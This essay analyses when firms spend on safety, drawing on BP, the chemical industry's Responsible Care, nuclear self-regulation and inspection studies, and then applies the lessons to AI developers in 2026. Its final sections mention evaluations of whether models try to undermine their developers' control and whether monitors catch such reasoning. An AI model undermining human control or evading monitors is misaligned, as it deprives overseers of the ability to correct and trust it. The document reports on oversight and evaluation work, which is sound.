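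Raising the platforms does not prove that the executives privately accepted the science they publicly disputed. Suppose that raising a $3 billion platform costs an extra $10 million. The expense is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the platform by more than a third of a percentage point, so an executive who sincerely thought the science was probably wrong could still approve it.

The remedies also differed in price and effect. A company could protect a platform with some extra steel and receive the whole benefit. To reduce global warming, it would have had to sell less oil, and its competitors might then have sold more. Who bears the loss and what the remedy costs would both lead a firm to protect itself first, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

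Anthropic's decision to delay training a model while it improved its protection against theft fits this pattern. The work protected the company's own property and did not depend on rivals' cooperation.

Together with Texas City and Boeing, the oil companies' conduct suggests that firms are more likely to spend on a danger when it threatens them, but they do not do so reliably. They are also more likely to spend when the remedy is cheap, when engineers can easily include the danger in their calculations, and when the managers who control the budget would suffer if they were wrong.

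### Disasters that never happened

Texas City and the 737 MAX are famous because people died. Investigators rarely study successful prevention, so a collection of disasters overstates how often companies neglect hazards, just as Revelio Labs' sample of large data breaches overstated how often companies hired late.

Suppose 1,000 plants discover a serious hazard. Most deal with it, and each of these then has a 1 percent chance of disaster over the next ten years. The others neglect it, and each has a 20 percent chance over the same period.

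| Response | Plants | Chance of disaster | Expected disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealt with the hazard | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Neglected it | 100 | 20% | 20 |

An investigator who studied all 29 disasters would find neglect in 69 percent of them, although only 10 percent of all the plants had neglected the hazard. Studying disasters can show that neglect is dangerous and how it comes about, but not how common it is.

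Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators search for warnings after an explosion and will find some at almost any large company. When BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 safety audits from 2003, they found weak leadership and accountability in 28 business units. Most of those units had no accident like the Texas City explosion. A manager who receives many warnings may reasonably struggle to tell which one matters.

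In the case of Texas City, however, BP could see clearly from its figures at the time which refinery needed the money. According to a presentation in August 2004, Texas City accounted for more than 90 percent of that year's losses from fires, explosions and similar accidents at all BP's refineries. It also ranked 79th out of 82 US refineries for the time its equipment was available to run.

The studies of airlines and workplaces avoid the selection problem because they include firms that had few accidents or none. Their results are much less dramatic, with accident and injury rates typically changing by 5 to 12 percent when a firm's finances changed a great deal. Most firms therefore probably kept up most of their precautions when money was short. This is reassuring for harms a firm can survive and learn from, but less so for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

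Researchers can still learn little from these averages about how firms respond when they first discover a hazard, because airlines and factories had known about theirs all along. To measure that response, they would need to follow every firm that received a similar warning, including those that prevented an accident. Such a study should include the BP refinery head who refused to make the full cuts in 1999, and who appears in the public record only because a different refinery exploded.

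## What made voluntary safety programmes work or fail

BP's managers cut spending at a refinery they had been told was dangerous, and nobody outside the company stopped them. Some industries have tried to prevent such failures through self-regulation, setting and enforcing their own safety rules. US chemical makers and nuclear power operators each did this after an accident damaged their whole industry's reputation. The nuclear operators sent inspectors to every plant and could put pressure on bad ones, while the chemical makers for years took each member's word that it was following the rules.

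### What the chemical companies promised

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also hurt the reputation of other chemical companies, as King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company could not repair its reputation alone.

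The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US chemical industry's main trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The programme's ten principles and six codes included more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, accidents, workers' health and transport. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

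The codes required members to follow certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly constrained the association by limiting how far competitors may punish one another.

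A simple inequality describes the choice that each member faced. Suppose that following the codes properly costs a company c, that the chance of being caught neglecting them is q, and that being caught costs the company L. If nothing else gives it a reason to comply, it does so only when

q·L > c

If compliance costs a company $2 million and expulsion would cost it $10 million in lost reputation, the company complies only if its chance of being expelled for not complying is more than 20 percent. In Responsible Care's first decade, nobody outside a company checked whether it complied, and the association expelled nobody, so the expected loss from not complying was close to zero.

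There was still a reasonable case that the programme would work. Executives who meet regularly may be ashamed to lag behind the others, or may gradually adopt higher standards. Their engineers can also copy methods that save money while reducing pollution. King and Lenox tested whether these influences were strong enough to make the programme work without penalties.

### Members and non-members

King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that US plants must send to the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

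A plain count of pounds emitted would have treated all chemicals as equally harmful. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year. The plant's score was based on

actual emissions − expected emissions

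A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more. If the score fell from one year to the next, the company had improved relative to similar producers.

The companies that joined were larger, better known and more polluting than others in the same industry. Heavier polluters would have had reason to join if membership hid the differences between companies. Membership was not a signal in Spence's sense, because any company could obtain it by signing its own report.

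After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically clear when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They also found that non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about 2.

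The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully have reported great progress even though its members had contributed less than their share of the acceleration in reductions. King and Lenox suggest a more favourable explanation, that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined and pushed them to improve.

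### Why membership could make things worse

Companies that find it hard to reduce pollution may be especially keen to join a voluntary programme, and they would then improve slowly whether or not it helped them. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* uses factors that influence a company's decision to join but should not affect pollution at the plant being studied.

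In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's hypothetical example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. They could estimate the effect of membership itself by comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme. This method, called instrumental variables, assumes here that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it much cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

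An early draft, covering 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, found no clear effect in its main results. The final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year at the time. The change between versions is a reason to doubt the exact size of the harm, but neither version found that members had become cleaner on average.

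A company may treat membership as a substitute for the expensive work of reducing pollution. Regulators may also inspect members less often because they trust the programme. King and Lenox add that a company facing a lawsuit could cite its membership as evidence that it was not negligent. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could not tell which of these explanations was right.

The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they put the US chemical industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. They counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital and, using a similar method, estimated that membership prevented about 3 a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only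 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates show a benefit, but they differ so much that its size is very uncertain.

Nobody checked members' accident precautions either, so a lack of checks cannot explain why the two results differ. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Where members already wanted to prevent a harm, the programme could help by showing them how. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also mention that plant managers may have prioritised the codes on accidents because Responsible Care was a response to Bhopal.

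### What changed with outside certification

Critics of the early programme mostly recommended outside checks, and the association eventually adopted them. In 2002 an industry representative responded to Lenox's criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. From 2005, every member of Responsible Care needed certification from an independent body.

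Two studies found no statistically discernible effect from adding third-party certification to a voluntary programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants.

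In the inequality above, certification raises q, the chance of being caught, but does not change L, the loss if caught. If the association still never expels anyone, a company loses little when a certifier finds fault with it. Certifiers also checked whether a company met the programme's technical standard for managing safety and pollution, but a company can have every required procedure without reducing its emissions.

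Certification may have helped despite these null results. Serious accidents are rare, so even a worthwhile reduction could be hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation. If the earlier estimates are right, members had also already prevented many of the most easily preventable accidents. But there is little evidence that certification alone can make a weak programme effective.

### The nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

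In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate, and in December nuclear operators formally established the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response to the commission's recommendations, according to WANO's *our history*. Rees gives the best-known account of the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and regards it as a surprising success.

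The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began its work by sending a team of people who had run reactors to every US plant. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the government's inspectors, argues that INPO's teams did better because they knew what to look for.

The institute then presents the results at an annual conference for the operators' most senior managers, who control the money. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session in which the chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. A chief executive whose plant ranks last therefore cannot claim ignorance, and his peers know the result too.

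Insurance adds a financial reason to take part. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insured. Operators also insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act, which makes them contribute if an accident at another plant costs more than that plant's own policy covers. Dubin and Rothwell's *Preparing for the Improbable* reports that the Act required about $660 million of cover in 1987. Operators would also suffer from the damage any accident did to public trust in nuclear power.

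The last resort is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which can close a plant. Rees calls it a "gorilla in the closet" that members would rather avoid. The institute normally keeps its assessments private, but King and Lenox report that it had twice shown one to the regulator. The regulator then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Both q and L in the inequality were large. Experts were likely to catch an operator that neglected safety, and the operator then risked embarrassment, trouble with its insurance and, at worst, the loss of its income from the plant.

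The evidence that this system worked is much weaker than the detailed accounts of it suggest. Almost every operator joined at about the same time, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its rules and enforcement after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out, and either change could explain much of the improvement. King and Lenox note that the institute also had an easier task than the chemical association, since it had fewer companies to watch and government regulation of the electricity market reduced competition between them.

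The regulator had weaknesses too. In 1996 the campaign group POGO complained that the commission had not verified 389 important safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. An institute that depends on a regulator's threats loses some of its power if the regulator accepts operators' claims without checking them.

### Reactors sold to profit-seeking owners

From the late 1990s, electricity reforms in the United States gave economists a way to study how profit affects nuclear safety. Until then, regulators set the prices at which utilities sold power from their reactors, and usually let them recover their costs from customers. After the reforms, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that earned the market price for each unit of electricity.

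Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Others expected them to be more careful, because an incident can shut a reactor for weeks. At a hypothetical price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut down. A regulated utility could often pass part of that loss to its customers, but an independent owner could not.

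In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared several measures of safety at reactors that were sold and reactors that were not, before and after the sales. She found that safety improved at the sold reactors, which also generated more electricity. In her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, she is slightly more cautious, writing that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

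This complicates the belief that the pursuit of profit always harms safety. It also seems to contradict the study of US metal mines, where injuries rose with metal prices. The results may differ because precautions often stop production in a mine, whereas at a reactor the incident itself stops production, so a higher price makes each day without incidents worth more. In the spending model, a more valuable output raises both H, the loss from an accident, and λ, what the firm gives up for each dollar spent on safety. Safety improves if H rises proportionally more than λ.

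Hausman's result has limits, especially for rare, large harms. Meltdowns, unlike ordinary incidents, are far too rare to compare between the two groups of owners. The Price-Anderson Act also caps what operators must pay for an accident, so a new owner has less reason to prevent an extreme disaster than to prevent a shutdown. Both groups of reactors remained under the same regulator, so the study shows the effect of the profit motive only under strict regulation. Hausman also warned that the reactors were ageing and that some might struggle to stay profitable. The research on airlines and indebted companies suggests that an owner short of money might be less careful.

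### Inspectors sent at random

The best evidence on outside checks comes from inspections that employers did not volunteer for. California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces to inspect from a list of eligible ones. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

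Random selection solves the problem with the research on Responsible Care. Regulators usually inspect workplaces after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to look dangerous even if the inspections help. Here, which employers were inspected was a matter of chance, so a later difference in injuries was probably due to the inspection.

Levine told the US Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries than the others and 26 percent lower costs for compensating injured workers. If both estimates are accurate, the average injury also cost about a fifth less, perhaps because the inspections prevented more of the serious injuries. Levine and his colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced sales, credit ratings, employment or wages, or made a firm more likely to close. With only 409 pairs of workplaces, they could have missed a small effect, especially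 on a rare event such as closure, but they would probably have detected a large cost to employers.

The savings on compensation suggest that firms do not already take every precaution that pays for itself. These employers had been bearing part of the cost of injuries, but they reduced it only after an inspector visited. The employers who were not inspected also knew that an inspector might come, so the comparison leaves out whatever safety the threat of inspection had already produced. The whole system of inspections may therefore prevent more than 9 percent of injuries.

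### Five conditions for a reliable programme

The programmes differed in several ways, so it is hard to say what caused each result. The table shows who did the checking in each programme and what a firm stood to lose.

| Case | Who checked | What a careless firm stood to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification, pollution | The company itself | Very little | No improvement, perhaps worse |
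| Responsible Care before certification, accidents | The company itself | Its own plant and workers | Fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Little, unless the association expelled it | No clear change |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Experienced operators, backed by the regulator | Standing, insurance and permission to operate | Great improvement according to Rees, but no comparison group |
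| Reactors after their sale | The same institute and regulator as before | Market revenue during a shutdown | Safety improved |
| Random inspections in California | Government inspectors | Fines, as well as the costs of injuries | 9 percent fewer injuries |

There is moderately strong evidence that firms do more to prevent harm when they bear the loss themselves. In Hausman's study, the owner's financial stake changed while the regulator stayed in place, and Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. However, the accident and pollution results come from separate studies, one of which has a wide range of estimates. Bearing the loss also does not guarantee sensible spending, as BP's experience at Texas City and the savings missed by Californian employers show.

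The evidence that outside checks reduce harm is the strongest, because it includes an experiment. But the experiment involved Californian inspectors with the legal power to impose fines, so it cannot separate the effect of being checked from the effect of possible punishment. Certification under Responsible Care came closer to a check without the threat of punishment, and it had no measurable effect. Who does the checking also matters. King and Lenox want "informed outsiders", but people who know an industry well enough to find its faults have usually worked in it. The nuclear institute used insiders for their knowledge and relied on the regulator for independence.

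It is less clear how much it helps when companies suffer for one another's failures. Both industries met this condition, but only one built a strict programme. Shared blame does seem to explain why such programmes begin. Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found them in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy. But a company bears only part of a shared loss. If a rival's accident cost 180 companies $1.8 billion, split equally, each would lose $10 million and have little reason to spend more than that on policing the rival. King and Lenox also point out that an industry worried mainly about its reputation can try to improve its image instead of its safety. The nuclear operators also shared a financial liability, which public relations could not reduce.

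The argument for credible penalties is persuasive but rests mostly on inference. It would explain why Responsible Care's members did not clean up faster when nobody checked them, and why certification later made so little difference. In another industry, British fines for data breaches led firms to seek more security staff, which also supports the argument. King reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of programmes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he says that the effective ones use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. Even companies that want to comply may need this discipline, because they will not keep paying for safety while others break the rules and undercut them. The evidence still lacks a study of one programme before and after it began to expel members.

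The case for letting safety staff stop work has the least direct evidence. At BP and Boeing, people who found a hazard could report it but could not overrule the managers responsible for the budget or the schedule. Research on banks' risk managers also suggests that this kind of authority helps, but does not establish that it causes better outcomes. None of the research on Responsible Care, the nuclear institute or the Californian inspections compared firms whose safety staff could stop work with firms whose safety staff could not.

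The power to stop work also costs money, since some stops will prove unnecessary. Suppose each stop costs $1 million and one in 50 prevents an accident costing $100 million. Fifty stops then cost $50 million and save $100 million, so the firm should want all of them. But a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's output sees 49 pointless delays for every useful one, and will be tempted to refuse them all.

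## Which of those conditions AI developers meet

A frontier developer in late 2026 has more to lose from an accident than the chemical companies did, and at least two developers have let outsiders check their work. But those outsiders cannot punish a careless company, and few developers have made clear who could stop a release the chief executive wanted.

### What a developer stands to lose

*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. The most dramatic chemical explosions cost their owners roughly 3 percent of their market value in the first days. If an accident cost Anthropic the same percentage, its shareholders would lose about $60 billion.

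The company could also pay large damages. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the share sale raised about $79 billion more. Limited assets give a small firm less reason to be careful, but they matter to Anthropic only for very large harms. If it paid $10 million per death, the value of a statistical life that Jones uses, damages for about 21,000 deaths would exhaust that money, and damages for 200,000 would equal the value of the whole company. A pandemic could kill many times that number, and most of the loss would remain an external cost.

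It is less certain that courts would make a developer pay. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI and Google also face wrongful-death claims from people who say that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves.

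Those last claims involve a known victim and a record of the conversation. A stranger injured by a weapon would have a much harder case, because they would have to show that a model helped to build it and that the help made a difference. Lawsuits can still become expensive. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety on its platforms. But the agreement came after years of complaints, and it also concerned the company's own users.

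### Insurance as a private regulator

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it may not be able to insure itself adequately against such claims. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Insurance can make a developer careless, because a firm has less reason to prevent a loss that somebody else will pay for (moral hazard). A lack of insurance does not by itself have this effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. An insurer that wants fewer claims can inspect its customers, charge risky ones more, refuse to cover those who ignore its safety standards, and pay for safety research.

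According to Trout, these efforts can outweigh moral hazard only if firms were taking too little care to begin with, perhaps because their assets are limited, they are racing for market share or their founders are overconfident. Whether insurers then correct the problem depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market is organised. Trout expects the largest benefit for catastrophes that harm people other than the firm's customers, because customers already punish a firm for ordinary product faults.

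Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $50 billion of harm, and the yearly chance of that harm is 2 percent. A premium that just covers the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the developer halves that chance and the insurer can verify this, the premium falls to $500 million. The developer's managers then see the benefit in that year's budget, whereas BP's managers at Texas City saw no such benefit. If the insurer cannot tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, the premium stays at $1 billion and gives the developer no financial reason to be careful.

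Trout doubts that useful cover will appear without a law, and proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. They would use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover only itself. In a mutual, developers would pay for one another's accidents, as nuclear operators do, so they would have a reason to inspect one another.

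The proposal does not remove the difficulty in Anthropic's prospectus, because requiring insurance by law does not enable anyone to price it. Trout also cites critics of regulation by insurance, who have examples of insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. A single insurer would have no rival to undercut, but box-ticking could still occur. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but belongs to an industry that compulsory insurance would help.

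### What the rules say about resources

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating safety investment. Its chapter on safety and security requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people who manage its most serious risks. The chapter lists staff, money, information and compute but sets no minimum for any of them, so a company has about as much freedom to decide what is "appropriate" as Anthropic has under its own promise of "proportional" safeguards.

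Signing the code is voluntary, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can sign it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so its largest possible fine in 2026 is about $138 million. In 2027 the maximum will exceed $1 billion, because revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was already $33.2 billion.

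California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. Each company also writes its own framework, so it can protect itself by promising little. Stelling and colleagues add that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

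| Measure | Does it affect safety resources? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, it covers staff, money and compute but sets no amounts | In operation, and fines under the AI Act are possible |
| California's SB 53 | No, it mainly requires disclosure | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it mainly requires safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
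| Illinois's SB 315 | It provides for annual outside audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Only indirectly, because controls and auditors cost money | Signed in September 2026, not legally binding |
| Embedded evaluators | Only if the company lets them examine resources | Work has begun at Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed agreements |

These rules also make voluntary spending harder to identify. If a developer that has signed the EU code hires more safety staff, it may be responding to the danger, to the code or to both.

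### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. Six people from METR now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined details from METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly challenge a removal.

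Six people are few for a company of about 5,300, and Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the biological and chemical part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying for the model testing that Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will do. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

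Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For Anthropic, that minimum averages $200 million a year, about a sixth of what its safety research may already cost in compute alone. The company could therefore reach the minimum without increasing its safety spending.

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, with four groups that have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will spend six weeks on its alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz's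 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares this to contract work.

None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal chat system, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

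OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up. ITPro attributes the arrangement to political pressure. If ITPro is right, OpenAI may restrict the evaluators again once the pressure fades.

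The evaluators could help settle the question of spending only if somebody asked them to. OpenAI's four assignments concern models, tests and monitoring, and none covers how many people or chips are devoted to safety. Anthropic has more definite plans, as it wants outsiders to check its measures of compute. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute as commercially sensitive information that the company can share with evaluators but not with the public.

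### Penalties and shared blame

Evaluators make it more likely that somebody will notice neglect, but they add little to the consequences for the company. They can publish a damaging report, which matters to a company that sells shares and wants customers' trust, but they cannot fine the company or keep its model off the market. The White House accord adds no penalty either. This arrangement resembles certification under Responsible Care, which had no measurable effect.

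However, the US government can stop a release. In June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The threat of suspension is far greater for a developer than that of a $1 million fine, and it could support industry self-regulation as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports the work of the nuclear operators' institute.

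But a threat changes a company's safety spending only if the company expects more safety work to protect it. The nuclear institute could show its regulator a bad assessment of a particular plant. There is no comparable process for passing METR's findings to the Commerce Department. President Trump has also praised AI executives for their "self-policing" and signalled that he will let them continue, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

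Developers suffer from one another's accidents. OpenAI's break-in led Anthropic to search its own records and brought scrutiny to the whole industry. Frontier developers are also few, so they could watch one another more easily than the chemical association could watch its members. But unlike the nuclear operators, they compete directly for customers, and each could gain from a rival's minor embarrassment.

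### Who can stop a model

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, graded nine AI companies in its Summer 2026 index. It collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades without publishing the individual ones.

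For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. It could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about release. It also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

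Stelling and colleagues reached similar conclusions by scoring twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent to Anthropic's 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 percent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

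The two assessments are less independent than they look, because both rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. A safety team with a real but undocumented veto would earn a low score, and xAI may have lost marks for not answering the institute's survey. Both assessments also predate the July incidents and OpenAI's later rule on pausing after severe alerts, which gives staff more authority than either assessment could reflect. That rule should help when a test has gone wrong, but it does not settle who could block a profitable model whose dangers were in dispute.

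Staff who cannot stop a release can still report a danger if the law protects them. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it probably does not protect staff who speak to a private evaluator. This gap matters at OpenAI after its disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues feared their phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. Employees with that fear will say less to the evaluators OpenAI has just invited in.

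Meta has a similar problem. The institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

### Shareholders and founders

A stock-market listing could add to the pressure to release models quickly, because investors can replace the directors of most listed companies. Anthropic's investors cannot do this, since its seven founders jointly control a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may take decisions that conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term, The Straits Times reports.

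This arrangement protects safety spending from shareholders only as long as the founders want it protected. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a committee on safety and risk, but its only members so far are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. Insulation from investors can also work against safety. Meta, for example, had pushed back for years against shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings.

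The stronger financial pressure may come from suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Its cash and the proceeds of the share sale would cover about three years of payments at the first year's rate, so it is not short of money in the way that the indebted firms with high injury rates were. But it has to grow to pay the rest, and a long pause would slow that growth while most of the payments would still be due.

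Staff have a financial interest too. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares from the first day of trading, but would have to hold most of the rest for up to six months. Someone who discovers a serious hazard during those months may have to choose between raising it and protecting the price of shares that they and their colleagues cannot yet sell. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which reduces this conflict for them but does not remove it.

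On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Taken literally, this promise goes further than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it reportedly would not pause unless it had a significant lead. But Amodei did not say what test a model would have to fail, or who could hold the company to the promise. If Anthropic paused while a rival was level with it, that would be good evidence that he meant it.

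### Spending rules or tested results

A government could go further than the EU code and require developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. The obvious objection is that developers would comply only on paper, for example by writing longer reports or relabelling capability research that also makes models a little safer. The invented company discussed earlier could meet a 30 percent requirement by choosing the broadest definition of safety, without reallocating any compute.

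Regulators could instead require results and have auditors test them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. The claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI include that models have not tried to undermine human control during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. A developer that had to prove claims like these could choose the cheapest method that worked, and would gain nothing by relabelling its research.

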